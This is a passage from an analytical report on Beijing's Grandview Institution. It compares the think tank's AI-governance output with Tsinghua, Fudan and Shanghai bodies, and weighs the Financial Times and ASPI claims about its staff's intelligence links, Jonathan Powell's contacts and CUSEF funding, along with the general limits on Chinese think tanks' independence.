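Zhu made a similar point about definitions in her earlier article on strategic stability. She cited two broader definitions than the nuclear one from Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at arms talks with Russia. Under these, stability means either that nuclear powers do not fight each other or that countries live in harmony. She wanted China and the United States to agree on a definition before their officials negotiated.

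The May 2026 summit produced the phrase without an agreed meaning, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". Negotiating about warheads or AI on that basis would be harder, so Zhu may still be right about the talks themselves.

### Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai

CISS at Tsinghua is the closest comparison, because it does for AI roughly what Grandview does for nuclear risk. It began a dialogue on AI with Brookings in October 2019, more than four years before the US and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva, and had completed fourteen rounds by February 2026. CISS has also published reports on AI and studies of AI terms, which address for AI the problem that Zhu took up for fail-safe. The two institutions share at least one person, Zhang, who sits on CISS's academic committee, though this doesn't show that he takes part in the AI dialogue.

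The difference shows on China-US Focus, where Zhang and Zhu publish. Of ten consecutive articles the site filed under AI between April 2023 and February 2024, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wrote three, and two CISS scholars wrote one together. The only one by a Grandview researcher was Zhang's article on new rules, which carried a Tsinghua byline.

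Other Chinese institutions work on AI governance full time. Tsinghua has a second body, the Institute for AI International Governance, which runs a yearly international forum. Its annual review, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), covers robotics, shortages of energy and computing power, and the spread of open-source models.

Fudan University in Shanghai has a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Its *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), written by Yao and co-authors for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference, covers developments since China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. The center has also made its own assessment of AI governance worldwide, because it considered Stanford University's index of more than forty indicators too focused on technical strength and wanted to pay more attention to poorer countries at the margins. After the May 2026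 summit, the center wrote about advanced chips and export controls, and called the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI "promising".

Grandview, a small private think tank, is perhaps more fairly compared with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which also specialises in international relations, than with two of China's richest universities. In 2023 the Shanghai Institutes published a report on international rule-making for AI by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, who included specialists in public policy and new media. A think tank evidently doesn't need a laboratory to publish on AI governance, so Grandview's small output looks more like a choice of subject than a lack of means.

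Grandview is also weaker in technical expertise. Its best-known researchers made their careers in security policy, military analysis and arms control, and none is known for work on machine learning. This is less of a handicap when it hosts dialogues than when it publishes, because it can invite engineers to take part. However, the participants named in accounts of its dialogues were mostly former officials, officers and nuclear specialists.

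Access to officials is harder to compare. Universities are public bodies, and in Grünberg and Stec's typology their think tanks have a more direct route to policymakers than private ones do. Serving officials have nonetheless attended Grandview's fail-safe workshops, and its staff accompanied the American delegation to the Foreign Ministry. This is good access for a private body on nuclear risk, but there is no sign that officials consult Grandview about AI.

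Surveys of Chinese AI expertise are a poor test of Grandview's standing. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed Chinese views on AI in nuclear command, the AI subject closest to Grandview's work. It drew on published commentary, such as an April 2025 article by Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies on how AI in nuclear command could raise the risk of escalation. Such surveys cover people who write about AI, but Grandview publishes only about five items a year and spends much of its effort on private meetings. It could therefore have some influence on how the two countries talk about AI and nuclear weapons without appearing in a survey. A surveyor might also count Zhang Tuosheng under Tsinghua rather than Grandview. If Grandview were missing from a list of institutions that host US–China security talks, that would be stronger evidence of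 low standing.

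## Is Grandview independent? Reporting, research and replies

Grandview calls itself independent. Its independence became a political question in Britain in November 2025 because Jonathan Powell, the prime minister's national security adviser, had worked with Grandview before he took the post. Powell had been Tony Blair's chief of staff and Britain's chief negotiator on Northern Ireland. He founded Inter Mediate in 2011 and, according to Inter Mediate's *Our Founder*, supported peace talks in Colombia, Mozambique and the Basque Country before he returned to government in 2024.

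### The Financial Times report

The main account is the Financial Times' *UK’s Powell co-hosted events with think-tank linked to Chinese intelligence* (20 November 2025). Powell had co-hosted and attended events with Grandview, and its experts met him at least four times while he headed Inter Mediate. The newspaper drew on research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank in Canberra. ASPI found that several senior people at Grandview had past or present links to military intelligence or to the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign spy agency.

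ASPI doesn't seem to have published this research separately, so outsiders have to judge it by the people the newspaper named:

| Person | Post at Grandview | Link | Past or present | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren Libo | Founder | Reporter for Xinhua | Past | Biography on Grandview's website |
| Zhang Tuosheng | Director of the academic committee | Career in PLA academic institutions, and a post at the Chinese embassy in London | Past | Public biographies |
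| Zhang Tuosheng | As above | Chair of the academic committee of the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), which western analysts call PLA-affiliated | Past, according to Zhang | Newspaper's account and Zhang's reply |
| Ouyang Wei | Deputy director of the academic committee | Director of the China Association for International Friendly Contact | Unclear | Public biography |
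| Tian Shichen | Former vice-president | Military career with spells in intelligence and at the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces | Past | Public biography |
| Li Wei | Senior research fellow | Assistant to the president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Present | Grandview's website |

These links differ a lot in strength. Ren's link is to a state news agency, not an intelligence service, and Bethany Allen, who leads ASPI's investigations on China, thought he acted more as a convener for other key figures. Tian has the clearest background in intelligence, but he has left Grandview.

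Ouyang's link has little significance unless the friendship association is a front for a PLA department that collects intelligence and runs propaganda. Western analysts and a 2011 US congressional report describe it as one, but the association's website names the foreign and civil affairs ministries as its controllers.

Li's connection is the strongest because it is current, assuming Grandview keeps its website up to date, and because Chinese state media have placed CICIR under the Ministry of State Security. But Grandview published the connection itself, which would be odd if it wanted to hide it. CICIR also does a lot of ordinary, visible research. Liu, who runs one of CICIR's institutes, described his impressions of US–China arms control talks in a Chinese magazine.

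ASPI has critics too. Laurenceson (2022), who directs the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, pointed out that ASPI receives multi-million-dollar government grants without competing for them. This funding is no reason to doubt the biographies, which anyone can check. It is more relevant to Allen's judgement that such links were "not normal for an unofficial think-tank", because that judgement requires a comparison with similar Chinese institutions, which neither she nor the newspaper gave.

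### The replies

Zhang told the newspaper that he had left CFISS several years earlier and that it had no relationship with Grandview. Peking University still listed him under CFISS in 2023, so either the university used an old title or he left more recently than his answer suggests. Neither Grandview as an institution, nor Powell, nor Inter Mediate seems to have published a reply to the claims about Grandview's staff.

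Unnamed British officials responded that Powell had dealt with China since the Hong Kong negotiations 30 years ago, and that people who work with Beijing knew Grandview to be an "interlocutor" for the Chinese government. One said it was "not a serious position" to want engagement with China without talking to people close to the Communist Party.

In this reply, the officials concede most of what ASPI had argued about Grandview, because an interlocutor for a government is not independent of it in any strong sense. The officials and ASPI seem to disagree mainly about whether Powell's contacts are a cause for concern.

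Grandview and Inter Mediate continued their partnership after the article. According to CUSEF, they held the third round of their security dialogue in Beijing less than four weeks later. They had presumably planned it long before, but the Americans could still have stayed away, and four former senior officials came.

### Powell's meetings and the Foreign Office

Much of the detail about Powell's contacts comes from Guido Fawkes, a partisan British blog hostile to the Labour government. Its posts are useful as leads but are poor evidence of what the contacts mean.

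Guido Fawkes' *Jonathan Powell's full China dossier* (2026) reports that Powell attended a Grandview seminar on the war in Ukraine in August 2023, gave a lecture there on North Korea and mediation two days later, and returned in March 2024. These visits are consistent with the Financial Times' count of at least four meetings. One would expect a professional mediator to discuss these subjects.

According to the blog, Powell chaired the first Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue in Beijing on 21–22 September 2024, about two weeks after he was formally appointed the prime minister's envoy for negotiations on the Chagos Islands. If the date is right, he already held a government role when he chaired the meeting, though not his present one. The government replied, as quoted on the blog, that he had conducted all activities "in that role" appropriately. It is unclear from this whether the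 government regarded the dialogue as part of the role, but presumably it didn't, since the Chagos Islands have little to do with US–China nuclear policy.

The blog has also reported contacts between Grandview and the Foreign Office. Guido Fawkes (2025) described a closed-door seminar on 7 April 2025. In early 2026 the blog claimed, based on a freedom of information request, that there had been at least four meetings since the previous August. No established news organisation seems to have confirmed either claim.

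Members of Parliament have asked about these contacts, without learning much:

- In July 2025 one asked whether Foreign Office ministers or officials had met Inter Mediate. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025), referred to quarterly disclosures of ministers' meetings and ignored the officials.
- In March 2026 the government declined to publish the minutes of a minister's meeting with Inter Mediate on 22 October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).
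- The same month, a minister answered a question about whether the foreign secretary had met Grandview in 2025 by citing the quarterly disclosures again, as Parallel Parliament's *Grandview Institution* (2026) records.
- In May 2026 the Cabinet Office would not comment on whether Powell had joined a meeting between Grandview and Stephen Lillie, a British diplomat, in Beijing on 22 October 2025. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Relations* (2026).

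The last answer was routine and shouldn't be read as a hint. The government had used the same wording a month earlier about Powell's meeting with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, according to Parallel Parliament's *Jonathan Powell and Wang Yi* (2026). It had also told the House of Lords in October 2025, before the Financial Times article, that it never comments on the national security adviser's outside meetings, as Parallel Parliament's *National Security Adviser* (2025) shows. The question is slightly more informative, because an MP who gives a name, a city and a day has probably seen a document, but it doesn't prove that the meeting took place.

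Grandview probably did have some meetings with Foreign Office officials, and they would have been fairly ordinary. In March 2025 the head of the Foreign Office's strategic stability team for China and the Indo-Pacific visited Tsinghua University's security centre with several colleagues, and the centre announced the visit on its website (CISS 2025). Grandview works on the same subject. The British government could probably confirm that such meetings take place without revealing what anyone said, but it has refused, so the main source on them is a hostile blog.

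The Guido Fawkes blog has used stronger language over time. In October 2025 it used "front organisation" to describe a Chinese friendship association that it linked to CUSEF. By early 2026 it was using the phrase for Grandview itself and calling it "an unofficial arm of the CCP". The Financial Times had made a much weaker claim, reporting that some of Grandview's staff had links to intelligence bodies.

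### What is disputed about CUSEF

CUSEF has supported Grandview's US–China security dialogue, so doubts about CUSEF also affect Grandview. CUSEF presents itself as a private foundation that promotes understanding between the two countries. Its critics see it as part of the Communist Party's "united front" work, which aims to win over influential people outside the party, including foreigners.

The critics' best evidence is CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, who was Hong Kong's first chief executive after the 1997 handover and then, for many years, a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body at the centre of united front work. In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin declined CUSEF's money after Senator Ted Cruz objected to these connections. A digest from China-US Focus (2024), the commentary site that CUSEF runs, lists Tung as founder and chairman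 emeritus, with business figures as chairman and vice-chairmen. It also names the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a state think tank, as a supporter of the site.

CUSEF is therefore close to the Chinese state, but it is less clear whether it takes orders from it. Guido Fawkes described CUSEF as "a stream of work" under the friendship association, but gave no evidence. Having a founder with a senior political post would explain why CUSEF backs talks that Beijing welcomes, even without instructions. This does not show that CUSEF chose the topics or the Chinese participants for Grandview's dialogue. Similarly, Ford Foundation money does not make Grandview an American project.

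### Limits that apply to every Chinese think tank

Grandview would face political limits even if its staff had no contact with intelligence officers. Since 2013 the party has pushed think tanks to support its programme. In 2015 the Central Committee and the State Council issued principles for "think tanks with Chinese characteristics", and the first was to uphold the party's leadership.

Grünberg and Stec describe several consequences for think tanks that talk to foreigners. Messages to foreign audiences have to fit Beijing's positions in both official and Track II talks, although participants needn't repeat official phrases word for word. Researchers need approval to travel or to engage with foreign partners, and the process has become more restrictive. A counter-espionage law in force since 2023 sets harsh penalties for mishandling loosely defined "sensitive data". People who stray too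 far from the official line risk their careers and sometimes their safety.

Grünberg and Stec have no case study of Grandview, but they discuss a similar think tank, the Center for China and Globalization (CCG). CCG is also private, based in Beijing and active in unofficial diplomacy, and it calls itself independent. Until 2021, its founder, Wang Huiyao, sat on the council of an association guided by the party's United Front Work Department. Grünberg and Stec concluded that CCG was probably closer to the party-state than it admitted, though they acknowledged that they had no direct confirmation. CCG responded with a statement stressing that it was neither a government nor a party body.

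They say CCG can explain Chinese positions to foreigners and try out policy ideas on them without committing Beijing to anything. Any government wants this from a Track II dialogue, and the US government presumably also values it when retired American officials do the same.

Their evidence is better on the rules than on what happens in closed-door exchanges, which they conceded are hard to capture. They worked from policy documents, case studies and public statements. Some of what they report about Chinese participants holding back is anecdotal and comes from talks with Europeans. Nuclear specialists discussing false alarms may have more freedom than people discussing Taiwan, or less, because so much of their subject is secret.

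### Links, money and direction

The argument against Grandview's independence often runs several claims together. They need different proof:

- **A past post.** A reliable biography is enough. Tian's and Zhang's careers meet this standard. A past post can explain someone's training and friendships, but not who instructs them today.
- **A current post.** This takes an up-to-date staff list or confirmation from the employer. Li Wei's listing comes close. It would mean that he has obligations to CICIR, not that CICIR runs Grandview.
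- **State funding.** This takes accounts or contracts. Grandview's advertised work for government makes some state income likely but doesn't prove it.
- **State direction.** This takes an instruction, a veto, a cancelled event or the testimony of someone who worked there. Nobody seems to have published anything of the kind about Grandview.
- **Espionage.** This takes a prosecution, an expulsion or a warning from a security service that names the institution. The Financial Times did not accuse Grandview of spying. It did mention a warning from MI5, the British domestic security service, but that concerned Chinese approaches to people who work in Parliament.

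Government funding alone doesn't show that a government directs a think tank. By that standard, ASPI would be government-directed too. Independence is harder to establish in China, though, because a think tank there cannot safely oppose the governing party. The analysts in the Financial Times article made the same point about former spies, saying that think tanks in a democracy can employ them and still be independent of the government of the day.

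The biographies therefore matter less to the question of independence than they first appear to. Grünberg and Stec's general finding already rules out independence in the western sense, whoever Grandview employs. The biographies do suggest that Grandview is closest to the military and security side of the state.

Grandview's access to officials is probably better evidence of official trust than the past jobs of its people. Allen said it had "remarkable convening power" for an unofficial body, and that foreign government and military delegations met senior Chinese officials through it. The Foreign Ministry visit after the 2025 fail-safe workshop is consistent with this. A private body could not keep such access for long if the authorities objected. But Grandview could have official trust and still choose its own projects within limits it understands well, which seems the most likely arrangement.

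### Why foreigners talk to it anyway

A dialogue on nuclear risk needs people who know how armed forces behave. Retired officers can say whether a commander would believe a warning, which safeguards would annoy their users, and which office would have to approve a change. They also know whom to contact when they get home. The American side chooses its participants the same way, which is why a former head of US Strategic Command has attended Grandview's meetings.

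Retired Chinese generals are common at other dialogues. According to CUSEF, Chen Xiaogong, whom Guido Fawkes identifies as a former head of PLA intelligence, joined former foreign ministers of South Korea and Singapore at the North Pavilion Dialogue, a conference in Beijing. In October 2025 NCUSCR, a long-established American body, held a security dialogue with CFISS, the foundation that counted against Zhang in the Financial Times article. Ruling out everyone who has contact with such people would exclude most Chinese security specialists.

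The same connections are a reason for care. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst who heads the Jamestown Foundation, told the Financial Times that Chinese think tanks in general, rather than Grandview in particular, serve both as cover for espionage and as a way to deliver talking points convincingly. Foreign participants can't tell from a friendly dinner whether either is happening, so they should assume that an account of the meeting will reach the government and say nothing they wouldn't tell a Chinese official directly, including gossip about colleagues. They should also check important claims elsewhere.

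It is also hard to interpret a Chinese participant's departure from the official line. Grünberg and Stec suggest that the person may be brave, the authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful, or they may have arranged it. One of their examples is Zhou Bo, the retired senior colonel who wrote in the western press that China was restraining Russia from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He later attended Grandview's December 2025 dialogue. They advise more suspicion when a message appears in a foreign language or on a foreign platform. By that standard, Zhang's admission on China-US Focus that the US–China hotlines had not worked well deserves some caution, though it would count for more if he also made it in Chinese to Chinese readers.

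Grünberg and Stec still favour keeping these contacts, because they allow conversation to continue when official relations are bad. The argument is particularly strong for nuclear risk, since official talks are most likely to stop during a crisis. Talking to a think tank with no route to the Chinese government would be less risky, but a warning given to it about a dangerous misunderstanding might never reach officials.
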